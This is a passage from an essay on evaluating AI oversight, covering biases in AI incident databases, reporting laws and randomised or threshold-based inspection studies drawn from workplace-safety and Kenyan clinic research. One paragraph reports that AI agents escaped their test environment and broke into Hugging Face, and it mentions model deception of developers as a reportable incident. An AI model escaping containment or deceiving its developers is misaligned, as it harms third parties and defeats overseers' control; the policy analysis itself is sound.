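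The new state laws aim to bring more incidents to light. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. If the law succeeds, the number of known incidents should rise even if nothing becomes more dangerous.

### What incident records leave out

Most published counts of AI incidents come from three public collections: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions, which differ. The AIID includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm. AIAAIC requires a "sudden" event that "becomes public", which seems to rule out harm that builds up slowly or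 that victims keep to themselves.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters a harm has to pass before it enters an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. If 70% of the harms reaching each of these six filters passed it, only about 12% would enter the database. A dramatic failure of an American chatbot is likely to get through. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

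The way the databases collect and count reports also affects trends. Volunteers submit reports to the AIID, and 123 named contributors account for 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so the count could fall if a few of them lost interest. The OECD monitor gathers news automatically and may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for chatbot conversations in the United States that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matches for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

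Newer collections have similar limits. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, counts a malware campaign as one record, however many victims it had. Its counts also depend on who publishes reports, and few people report when a safeguard works. The paper warns that the counts can't be used to estimate how common failures are or whether safeguards work.

Mandatory reporting should help, but the duties in force cover very little. California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s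 first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). California's count of critical incidents therefore omits an attack that the state sued over. New York's count will have the same gap, because the RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

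The European Union's AI Act covers more. It will require providers of high-risk systems to report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights and major disruption of infrastructure, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. But Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a duty to combine or publish the reports. In California, developers and members of the public file reports confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Each report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. None of these items measures how much people use the model, so even a researcher with access to every report couldn't calculate an incident rate.

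Developers hold much fuller data on their own systems, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, but outsiders rarely see it. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved. Companies are legally liable for misstatements in these filings, but they had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Half of the incidents were of a type that the company had never disclosed as a risk, before or after the incident.

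### Estimating use and reporting separately

In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed ways to get more out of this poor data. Mengesha and colleagues have the analyst first write a precise question in a fixed form: among these people or systems, exposed in this way, how many harmful events occur in this period? The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurement is the best evidence, followed by a combination of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

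The label depends on the trends in exposure and harm per use. The problem is "escalating" if both are rising and "receding" if both are falling. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, and "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising. A simulation then shows how easily the label could change given the uncertainty in the estimates.

Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The estimated number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations with such responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%, and the label is "mitigating", although that label has only a 59% probability in the simulation.

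The example shows why exposure matters, but the whole fall in harm per conversation comes from one company's report of its own test results, a source that an effect study should avoid. Mengesha and colleagues had no independent count of bad conversations, so they multiplied the estimated number of conversations by a failure rate based on OpenAI's published tests of its own models. The rate was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They applied these rates to every company's chatbots. If an audit law had taken effect in August 2025, its supporters could have cited the fall as evidence that the law worked.

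Comparing trends has another weakness when the aim is to evaluate a law that requires reporting, because the law changes the bias in the data on the day it takes effect. A constant bias does cancel out, which is why Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels. They also say that current data would be hard to match to the period of a policy.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow more methods from epidemiology in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They first correct for delay, because news of an incident can take months to reach a database. For example, if a database usually receives 60% of a month's incidents within three months, six known incidents from three months ago suggest a total of ten. They then divide the corrected count by a proxy for exposure. For some harms, they use Google search data to remove rises in reporting that come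 from media attention. This last step may also remove real increases in harm, because people probably search more when there is more harm.

Abraham and colleagues tested their approach on self-driving cars, for which a better record exists. Companies that test such cars in California must report every collision within ten days and must also report their mileage. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly number of incidents in the AIID was only weakly correlated with the official number of collisions (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delay raised the correlation only to 0.20. When the researchers used each source to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the results matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. This is strong evidence against using the AIID to judge whether a safety rule is working, at least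 for self-driving cars.

Adjusting for mileage also changed the trend. The raw incident count was flat, but incidents per million miles declined, which Abraham and colleagues read as a sign that growth in driving accounted for the number of incidents. The decline is quite uncertain, since a trend at least that strong would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant. They conclude that models like theirs can't determine risk without the judgement of experts who know the technology.

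The results are even shakier for deepfakes, since nobody knows how many deepfakes people make. Abraham and colleagues used the "stars" that programmers give to deepfake software on GitHub as a proxy for exposure. They report that a TikTok policy of August 2020 significantly reduced the risk, and that later frameworks such as the EU AI Act had no effect or a perverse one. This is one of the few attempts to estimate the effect of AI governance on harm, but it deserves little weight because the database contained almost no deepfake incidents until 2023, so TikTok's policy had hardly any to reduce.

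### How injury research handled self-reporting

Workplace safety researchers have faced the same problem for decades. OSHA requires employers to keep logs of injuries, and most early studies of inspections relied on them. But inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order employers to keep better ones, so recorded injuries can rise while a workplace becomes safer. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled, according to Levine's 2012 testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

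In their own study of inspections, Levine and two co-authors replaced the logs with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers medical care and lost wages after an injury at work. An OSHA inspection doesn't change an employer's incentives for recording these claims, so they allow a fairer comparison between inspected and uninspected firms.

Insurance claims miss many injuries too. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a study that linked individual cases in six states and found that compensation systems had missed over 180,000 injuries that caused lost work time. The main federal survey had missed almost 340,000, and about 69,000 were missing from both. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some employers don't record injuries because they fear higher compensation costs. Over a third of the health practitioners it surveyed had been pressured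 to give insufficient treatment so that nobody would have to record the injury. An incomplete source can still give the right percentage effect if inspection doesn't change the share of injuries that the source misses.

Sometimes the only outcome data available are self-reported. Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a study of a larger OSHA programme, took its injury rates from a survey of employers. OSHA audited a random sample of the responses against employers' logs and could impose large fines for false ones. An earlier comparison with compensation claims in Minnesota had found differences but no systematic under-reporting. These checks suggest that the responses were generally accurate, but inspections could still have led employers to report a larger or smaller share of their injuries.

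To limit this, Johnson and colleagues chose injuries that cause days away from work as their main outcome, because employers find these harder to misreport than minor ones. They also repeated the analysis without any workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, which removed about 7% of the workplaces assigned to inspection and 4% of the others. The difference suggests that inspections lead to such citations. It also means that the two groups are no longer quite comparable after the exclusion, so the second analysis is more useful as a check on the main result than as a replacement for it.

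Another option is to estimate how many cases are missing. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, did this for Sweden with the national injury register and the records of an insurance company. The method, called capture–recapture, uses the overlap between two lists:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

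Suppose 300 victims of an AI-assisted fraud complain to a regulator, banks know of 200 victims, and 60 people are on both lists. The regulator has heard from 60 of the 200 victims the banks know of, or 30%. If it has also heard from 30% of all victims, there are 1,000 in total. The lists name only 440 different people, so 560 victims would be on neither. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. If banks urge their customers to complain, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

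This would give a researcher the share of incidents that are reported, which is the missing term in the formula for incident counts. The researcher should estimate that share separately before and after a law, and for inspected and uninspected firms, because a difference in reporting could be mistaken for a difference in incidents.

### Records that AI companies don't write

For AI, the equivalent of a compensation claim is a record that someone outside the inspected company makes for their own reasons. Banks record fraud because they may have to refund the losses. Hospitals record admissions for treatment and billing. Insurers that cover losses from AI systems will build up claims data as more companies buy their policies. These organisations mostly don't record whether AI was involved, so a regulator that wants to use their data may have to pay them to add a question about it, ideally a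 year or more before the oversight begins.

Complaints are easier to get but depend more on who complains. To find out whether injury reporting differed by race and ethnicity, Sabbath, Boden and colleagues (2016), in *Obscured by administrative data?*, asked 1,568 hospital workers whether they had been injured and compared the answers with the employer's records. Researchers could do the same with people who use a chatbot or whose loan applications an AI system has refused. Surveying a random sample would also let them estimate what share of people report harm. However, people can only report harms they know about, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

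The numbers that AI companies publish about misuse are a poor measure of harm, because a company that hires more investigators will find more misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of incidents relative to use, warns that such disclosures depend on how much a company invests in detection.

Where no one outside the company records the harm, an independent re-test is probably the next best option. Testers could buy the product as ordinary customers and send it the same secret set of cases before and after the oversight begins, at both inspected and uninspected companies. They would know how many cases they sent and wouldn't depend on anyone to report a failure. A test result is still an indirect measure of harm, as described above, but the company doesn't choose the test or know when it is taking place.

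### Settling the outcome in advance

A researcher with many possible outcomes can nearly always find one that seems to show success. If a regime has no effect and the researcher tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will look significant is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Regulators and companies are also tempted to pick a favorable outcome, and they usually control which figures go into the press release. The remedy is pre-registration, which means publishing the outcome and the method of analysis before seeing the results.

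The OSHA study by Johnson and colleagues is a good example of how to commit to outcomes publicly. In July 2015 they posted their primary outcomes, statistical models and computer code on a public registry. They chose the models without looking at which workplaces OSHA had actually selected, by simulating 500 random selections on the data. Simulated inspections can't prevent injuries, so they preferred the models that most reliably found no effect. They later widened the study period from three years to four on each side of the inspection, corrected some mistakes, and posted an updated plan in January 2016. They also disclosed that they had dropped a planned analysis of business outcomes from the paper. These changes leave some room for doubt, but readers can see and judge them.

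The first step in evaluating an AI inspection regime is to name one primary outcome that the inspected party doesn't report. Suppose a state plans to inspect clinics that use AI to decide which patients need an urgent appointment. A good primary outcome might be emergency hospital admissions within seven days of a patient contacting the clinic, taken from insurers' payment records. The denominator, such as the number of people enrolled with each clinic, should also come from the insurers. If clinics supplied the number of patient contacts, they could lower their rate by counting more of the trivial ones. Researchers should use past data to check that the outcome is common enough, and closely enough tied to the AI system's decisions, for the study to detect a realistic effect.

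Before the first inspection, they should then register the outcome's exact definition, the data source, the period, the comparison group and the smallest effect that would matter. Otherwise, if the definition changed halfway through, such as through a new billing code, everyone would have an excuse to choose the version they prefer.

Finally, the plan should list the proxies and state the evidence that links each one to harm. For the clinics, the proxies might be the inspectors' checklist score, the AI system's error rate on secret test cases and the number of patient complaints. The evidence has to show that when something raises the checklist score, emergencies fall. A correlation between high scores and fewer emergencies isn't enough, because well-run clinics may do better on both. For most AI proxies, the plan would have to state that no such evidence exists yet. An effect study that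 measures both the proxy and the primary outcome is a good way to provide it. If no independent outcome exists, researchers can still study the proxies, but they should describe the result as an effect on test scores or paperwork and give no estimate of harm prevented.

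## Randomising who is inspected

Even with a good measure of harm, researchers need a group of uninspected firms with as much harm as the inspected firms would have had without inspections. The simplest way to get one is to choose at random which firms to inspect. Both groups then contain similar proportions of every kind of firm, even if the firms differ in ways nobody has recorded.

Suppose that, of the same 1,000 lenders, inspection cuts wrongful refusals from 10 to 7 at each of the 100 careless ones and leaves the other 900 at 2. If the regulator picks 500 lenders to inspect by lottery, each half will contain about 50 careless ones. Without inspections, both halves would average 2.8 wrongful refusals per lender. Inspection lowers the average in the inspected half to 2.5, and the difference of 0.3 is the true average effect. Any single draw can be uneven by chance, but statisticians can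 calculate how large the imbalance is likely to be.

The regulator could also hold the lottery among only the 100 careless lenders. It would find 7 refusals at the 50 it inspected and 10 at the other 50. A regulator can therefore keep concentrating on the riskiest firms and still randomise which of them it inspects.

### Why a lottery can be cheap

Most regulators have to ration inspections anyway. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme called Site-Specific Targeting for workplaces with high injury rates. Each year it listed the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates and about 7,000 with the next highest. Each area office entered how many workplaces on its list it expected to inspect, and OSHA's software picked that many at random. An office that finished its batch could draw another.

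OSHA used the lottery because it had too few inspectors, and researchers later used it for a study. AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014) reports that the study cost only about $153,000 because the researchers could use records that OSHA and others already kept. OSHA spent roughly the same amount on 45 of these inspections at the time.

Some offices inspected every workplace on a list and others never started one, so those lists offered no comparison between inspected and uninspected workplaces. Johnson and colleagues kept only the lists from which an office had chosen between 5% and 95% of the workplaces. After further exclusions, such as workplaces with a recent inspection, they had 16,141 of the original 91,831 listings. Researchers who use a lottery like this should compare workplaces on the same office's list, because the chance of selection differs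 between offices.

### Being chosen and being inspected

The regulator uses a lottery to choose which firms to inspect, but it doesn't always inspect the firms chosen. OSHA's inspectors could not find some of the chosen workplaces, and some offices got permission to stop before finishing a batch. Some workplaces that were not chosen one year were also chosen in a later one.

Researchers should compare all the workplaces the lottery chose with all those it didn't, whether or not an inspector visited. The difference is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of ordering inspections, including the ones that never happen. Comparing the workplaces that inspectors actually visited with the rest would bring back the selection problem, because a workplace that an inspector can't find may be about to close, for example.

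To estimate what a visit itself does, researchers divide:

effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share of chosen firms inspected − share of other firms inspected)

Suppose inspectors visit 80% of the chosen firms and 20% of the others, and the two groups average 9.4 and 10 incidents. The intention-to-treat effect is −0.6 incidents per firm. The lottery determined the inspection status of only 60% of firms (80% − 20%). Those firms must account for the whole difference, so the average effect of inspection on them is −0.6 ÷ 0.6 = −1 incident per firm.

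"Compliers" here are firms whose inspection depends on the draw, whether or not they obey the law. They exclude firms that inspectors would have visited anyway, perhaps after a complaint. Visits may do the most good at those firms, so the estimate shouldn't be applied to them without other evidence.

The division also assumes that being chosen affects harm only through the visit. This was reasonable for OSHA, because workplaces didn't learn they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced. It would fail if an AI regulator gave chosen firms 60 days' notice. Some firms would repair their systems after the notice and never get a visit, and the division would wrongly count the effect of those repairs as an effect of the visits. The division also assumes that the regulator never inspects a firm *because* the lottery passed it over.

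### The California study

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection from 1996 to 2006. In a 2012 paper, Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied 409 of these workplaces, all single-site firms with at least 10 employees. They matched each one with the uninspected firm closest in size in the same industry and region. The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the matched firms (95% confidence interval 2% to 18%) and 26% lower injury costs. Levine told Congress that the decline appeared to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

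They found no sign that inspections destroyed jobs. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the matched firms had gone out of business, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for employment than for sales, because the confidence intervals exclude a fall of more than about 0.5% in employment but allow a fall of as much as 8% in sales.

In the same testimony, Levine compared the analysis to a clinical trial. But CLEAR's reviewers classed Levine and co-authors' study as non-experimental, so they rated its causal evidence only "moderate". Cal/OSHA had picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to use similar uninspected firms across the state as their comparison group. Some of these may never have been eligible for the draw, and others may have been chosen but not visited, because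 inspectors had some discretion.

CLEAR's classification seems right, although the study is much better than an ordinary matched comparison. Inspectors chose these firms by random draw, not because of a recent accident, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the fall in injuries. Injuries had also followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections. However, the groups might not have stayed similar without the inspections. The researchers could have avoided this problem with a dated copy of each list from before the draw, so any AI regulator that inspects at random should keep such copies.

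### Three answers from one federal lottery

OSHA did keep its lists. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funded the federal study, summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces on the lists from 2001 to 2010. Being chosen for inspection reduced injuries involving days away from work by 3% over the year of the draw and the next three. The p-value was 0.07, so if inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Inspectors reached about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and Arnold Ventures puts the reduction at those workplaces at 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The researchers found no significant effect on the workplaces' sales, employment or survival.

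The 2023 paper by Johnson and colleagues reports a much larger effect from the same programme, with 2.4 (9%) fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Most of the gap comes from the choice of denominator.

| Calculation | Fall in serious injuries |
|---|---|
| Effect of being chosen, over four years | 3% |
| Divided by the 80% of chosen workplaces that had a visit | 4% |
| Divided by the average difference in inspection between the groups, about 50 points | 6% |
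| The same division, using the 2023 paper's five-year estimates of the effect of being chosen | 7% to 8% |
| Effect of an inspection as published in 2023 | 9% |

OSHA inspected 24% of the comparison workplaces within the following three years, but dividing by 80% assumes it inspected none. Arnold Ventures notes that this makes its 4% estimate conservative. Inspectors also took time to reach the chosen workplaces, and had visited only 18% of them by the end of the first calendar year. The appendix by Johnson and colleagues gives the share of each group inspected by the end of each year. Averaged across those years, the share was about 50 percentage points higher in the chosen group. Dividing by 50% instead of 80% raises the estimate to 6%.

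The 2023 paper also follows workplaces for an extra year, with a somewhat different sample and statistical model. It estimates the effect of being chosen at about 3.4% to 3.8%, and the same division then gives 7% to 8%. The rest of the difference presumably comes from how the full model handles the timing of visits, since the simple division assumes that an inspection has the same effect in every later year.

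Dividing doesn't strengthen the evidence for an effect, because it enlarges the uncertainty by the same factor as the estimate. The 3% is the best guide to whether these inspections work at all, because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance and it requires no assumptions about who would have been inspected. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and the 2023 version of the estimate only just passes the usual test of significance. For the effect of one more visit, 9% is probably closer to the truth than 4%, because the 4% comes from counting many inspected workplaces as uninspected.

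In the 2023 sample, 15% of the workplaces had no injury data after the draw, often because they had closed. The share was almost identical in the two groups, so the missing data is unlikely to have biased the comparison much.

Inspections assigned by the same lottery also affected workplaces outside it. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* reports that injuries fell by 7.7% at the inspected company's other sites in the same region, and found no detectable effect on other companies' workplaces nearby. A regulator that wants a clean comparison should therefore put all of a company's sites in the same group. Researchers call this cluster randomisation, because the lottery draws whole clusters of units that are likely to influence one another.

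### Randomising whole markets in Kenya

Inspecting a clinic can also affect competing clinics, because its patients may move to them. In *Randomized Regulation*, Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2022) therefore randomised entire local markets. They helped Kenya's Ministry of Health design a new inspection regime for public and private health facilities, which the government tested in three counties from November 2016 to December 2017.

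Inspectors had previously visited about 4% of facilities a year. Under the new rules, they scored each facility against a checklist of 471 items. The rules called for immediate closure of any facility that scored 10% or less or had no valid licence. A facility that scored between 11% and 40% had three months to improve before another inspection, and one that scored above 60% faced no risk of closure. Facilities in the comparison group also received the checklist, so the trial measured the effect of enforcing the standards rather than publishing them.

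The researchers grouped 1,348 facilities into 273 markets, each with a radius of at most 4 kilometres, because 73% of patients lived within that distance of the facility they used. A lottery assigned 90 markets to inspections alone and 96 to inspections plus public report cards, which required each facility to display a grade from A to D. The other 87 markets continued as before.

Patients did move, with public facilities in the inspected markets gaining 7.8 outpatients a day, or 19%. Private facilities that had been unlicensed at the start were 8.9 percentage points more likely to close, and lost 43% of their patients. If the researchers had randomised individual clinics, some of those patients would have gone to uninspected clinics next door, so those clinics would no longer have shown what happens without inspections. Closures would also have skewed the comparison, because a closed clinic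 has no checklist score. The inspected group would have been missing the clinics that closed, while the uninspected group still included its weakest clinics. Randomising markets let the researchers compare all the clinics that existed at the end, including new ones. They also found no significant effect of inspections on neighbouring markets.

A separate team measured the results three to eight months after the inspections ended. Checklist scores in the inspected markets were 5.2 percentage points higher than the comparison average of 35.5%, a gain of 0.49 standard deviations (the typical spread between facilities). Weighting facilities by their number of patients reduces the gain to 0.33 standard deviations, because small facilities improved more. Public facilities also improved, without any extra money. About 87% of the patient-weighted improvement came from facilities getting better, and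 very little came from bad ones closing.

These effects come from an inspection regime that ran behind schedule. Inspectors took seven and a half months to complete most of the first visits, instead of the planned four, and only 6% of facilities received all three inspections. The government took 70 days on average to enforce closures that were supposed to happen within one day.

Adding report cards to inspections made no significant difference to scores, which rose by 5.4 points with inspections alone and by 4.9 with both. This is weak evidence against publicity in general, because few patients noticed the cards. Even after the project handed out 65,000 flyers, the share of patients who had seen a card was only 8 percentage points higher than in the comparison markets.

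Bedoya and colleagues could not measure patients' health directly. Many deaths in Kenya go unregistered, and the records don't link deaths to facilities. They calculate that even with good records, a trial able to detect a worthwhile reduction in deaths could need more than a billion patients in each group. They reasonably point out that clinics did more than print out new instructions to raise their scores, since the largest gains were in buildings, equipment and supplies.

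The researchers also watched staff treat patients in 19,178 consultations and recorded whether they followed infection-control practices such as cleaning their hands. These practices weren't on the checklist, and they didn't change significantly. The researchers take this as reassurance that clinics hadn't neglected what inspectors didn't score, but it is also a reason to doubt that infections fell much. Before the trial, staff followed hand-hygiene rules on only 2% of the occasions that called for them, and better supplies won't prevent many infections if staff still don't clean their hands. The trial is strong evidence that inspections with sanctions can raise checklist scores, but much weaker evidence that they make patients safer.

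### Drawing lots for AI inspections

OSHA's design would suit a regulator that oversees many firms using high-risk AI systems. Suppose 3,000 letting agencies use AI to screen tenants, and a regulator can inspect 300 a year. It could inspect the 50 agencies with the most serious complaints, save a dated list of the other 2,950, and draw 250 of those at random. Researchers would then compare the 250 with the remaining 2,700. They should keep counting agencies that stop using AI after they are chosen, because giving up a faulty tool may be one of the main effects of inspection, as closure was in Kenya.

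Getting a list of firms is the harder part. Kenya's government had records of 938 health facilities in the three counties, but the researchers found that 202 no longer operated and 379 others were missing from the records. A register of AI users would probably be less complete, because a letting agency's software can't be seen from the street as a clinic can. A lottery drawn from a voluntary register would measure the effect of inspection only on firms that chose to register, which are unlikely to be the worst.

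If one vendor supplies many firms, the regulator should randomise by vendor. Suppose 20 vendors each sell triage software to 50 hospitals, and each hospital would have 10 serious errors a year without inspections. Inspectors visit half of each vendor's customers and find faults in the software. The vendors send the fix to all their customers, and errors fall to 6 at every hospital. A comparison of inspected and uninspected hospitals would show no difference, even though inspections had prevented 40% of the errors. If the regulator instead picked 10 vendors at random and inspected only their customers, it would find 6 errors per hospital among those customers and 10 among the rest.

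But the lottery now covers 20 vendors rather than 1,000 hospitals, so one unusual vendor could distort the result. The Kenya study had 273 markets, and few types of AI product have nearly that many suppliers.

The regulator could learn more from a two-stage lottery. It would first draw 10 vendors, then draw half of the hospitals that use each one and inspect only those. Comparing the chosen vendors' uninspected hospitals with hospitals that use other vendors would show how much a vendor's repairs help hospitals that weren't inspected. The difference between inspected and uninspected hospitals with the same vendor would show what a visit adds on site, for example by getting doctors to check the software's advice.

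Randomising by place makes more sense when the main risk is that customers will switch companies. Tenants look for homes in a particular city, so a regulator could choose cities at random. This would not work for a chatbot, which people can use anywhere.

A regulator that is legally required to inspect every firm eventually can still randomise the order. With 900 firms and enough staff for 300 inspections a year, it could divide the firms into three groups by lottery and inspect one group each year. After the first year, researchers could compare 300 inspected firms with 600 still waiting, and after the second, 600 inspected firms with 300 still waiting. After the third year there would be no comparison group left, so this design can miss effects that take several years to appear. Firms that know their turn is coming may also make repairs early, so the comparison would understate the effect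 of inspections.

### Whether it is fair to leave firms out

A regulator that can visit 300 of 3,000 firms will leave the public exposed to harm at the other 2,700 however it chooses. A lottery decides only which firms those are. It is also harder to influence than an official's judgement, because a firm can't lobby to change the result of a random draw.

The objection is stronger if the regulator already knows which visits would prevent the most harm, because a visit allocated by chance could then have prevented more harm elsewhere. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, The Regulatory Review, 2024) describes a simulation which suggests that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better. But the simulation depended on the results of the lottery. AI regulators don't yet have comparable evidence, so they would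 probably lose little by randomising at first, and they could target more of their visits as they learned which firms respond to them. If a regulator can already inspect every firm and has good evidence that inspection prevents serious harm, it should not withhold inspections for the sake of a study.

A regulator should never use a lottery to decide whether to respond to a known danger. In Kenya, inspectors could still visit a facility in the comparison markets after a serious complaint. An AI regulator should also investigate serious complaints and incidents in both groups. These investigations reduce the difference between the groups, but researchers can record them and adjust for them by dividing as described above. Relying on complaints protects people only if someone knows enough to complain, and patients and rejected tenants often don't. The regulator could partly make up for this by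 telling people in both groups when a firm uses AI to make decisions about them and how to report a problem.

Inspected firms may also complain that they bear costs their competitors avoid. The California results suggest that these costs are usually modest, though the estimate for sales is too imprecise to be sure. A regulator can spread the burden by leaving recently inspected firms out of the draw, as OSHA generally did for two years after an inspection. The patients, tenants and borrowers who might be harmed have the most at stake in an inspection lottery, and their claim to protection should count for more than a firm's wish to be treated like its rivals.

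Researchers may discover a danger at an uninspected firm, especially if they test its system to measure the outcome. They should agree with the regulator beforehand which findings they will report immediately, such as a triage tool that repeatedly sends heart attack patients home. These reports will make the comparison group somewhat safer, so the study will slightly underestimate the effect of inspection. The researchers can limit the bias by using test results from before each report and by counting the reports they made.

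## Using thresholds, start dates and other natural experiments

A regulator can't hold a lottery if a law applies to every firm from the same day, or to every firm above a certain size. Researchers can sometimes instead compare firms just above a threshold with firms just below it, or compare how harm changes in places with and without a new rule. Economists call these natural experiments, because something other than the researcher decides who comes under the rule. Each comparison relies on an assumption that a lottery would have made unnecessary and that researchers can only partly test.

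### Comparing firms on either side of a cutoff

Suppose a regulator inspects every firm with a risk score above 15. A firm that scored 30 probably differs in many ways from one that scored 5, but a firm that scored 15.1 should be much like one that scored 14.9. If firms just above 15 later cause much less harm than firms just below it, inspection is the most likely reason. Statisticians call this design regression discontinuity. Johnson used it to study OSHA's press releases.

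OSHA's targeting programme used a cutoff as well as a lottery. A workplace got onto the main list only if its rate of injuries and illnesses was high enough. The rate counted cases that led to time off, restricted duties or a job transfer, per 100 full-time workers. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces on either side of the cutoff. For inspections between April 2004 and August 2005, for example, OSHA used 2002 data and a cutoff of 15 in most industries, and Li and Singleton then looked at each workplace's rate in 2006.

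They fitted one line to the workplaces below the cutoff and another to those above it, giving the most weight to the closest workplaces, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. They did this for the share of workplaces inspected and again for the later case rate. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a planned inspection by 22.7 percentage points, or 22.4 after they adjusted for industry, state, year and union activity. As with the lottery, the effect of an inspection is the gap in harm divided by the gap in inspections:

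−0.40 cases ÷ 0.224 = −1.79 cases per 100 workers

Li and Singleton report the estimate of −1.79, about 20% of the case rate near the cutoff. The gap of 0.40 can be calculated from their other two figures.

A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading here. The average case rate at workplaces above the cutoff fell from 19.1 to 9.5 cases per 100 workers over four years, but only 30% of those workplaces had a planned inspection. Even if each inspection lowered the rate by 1.8, inspections would explain only about 0.5 points of the 9.6-point fall. Most of the rest was probably regression to the mean and a general decline in injuries. Both should affect a workplace at 14.9 about as much as one at 15.1, so neither creates a gap at the cutoff.

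### Testing the OSHA result

The design assumes that, without inspections, later case rates would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. That assumption would fail if employers could underreport cases to stay just below it, because the two sides would then contain different kinds of employer. It would also fail if another rule took effect at the same cutoff.

Researchers can check for manipulation by looking for a cluster of workplaces just below the cutoff. Li and Singleton found none, which makes sense because employers reported their rates before OSHA set the cutoff. Workplaces on either side also had similar industries, union activity and past inspections.

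Li and Singleton then ran two placebo tests, which look for a gap where there should be none. They applied the cutoff to data from 1996, which OSHA never used for targeting, and to states outside the programme. Neither test found a statistically significant gap in case rates, which they count in favour of their main result. But the estimated gaps were −0.50 and −0.28, compared with about −0.40 in the real programme. The placebo estimates are too imprecise to support the main result or to undermine it much.

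The main estimate is also imprecise. Even with 154,808 observations, its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.4 fewer cases. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the width of the band around the cutoff and how much the fitted lines can curve. An earlier study for the Labor Department used the same method on 2007 data alone and found a small, statistically insignificant effect. Li and Singleton got the same result when they limited their data to that year. They also found no effect one or two years after their main measurement.

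Another puzzle is that total cases, including minor ones, fell by only about 0.8, which could easily be due to chance. Li and Singleton suggest that inspections made some injuries less severe, so that they needed medical treatment but not restricted duties. Employers might instead have recorded similar injuries as less severe. When OSHA inspected workplaces again soon afterwards, it cited about 0.3% of those on each side of the cutoff for poor record-keeping. This is mildly reassuring, but employers may still have judged borderline cases differently. The evidence from the lottery deserves more weight than this study, which mainly adds some independent support for the view that inspections prevent injuries.

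Employers above a lower cutoff got a letter saying that their injury rate was high compared with the national average. Crossing the cutoff had no measurable benefit. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.2 cases, and the standard error makes a fall of more than about 0.04 unlikely. The Danish tax letters, by contrast, threatened an audit and stated its probability, so telling firms that they compare badly with others may not be enough.

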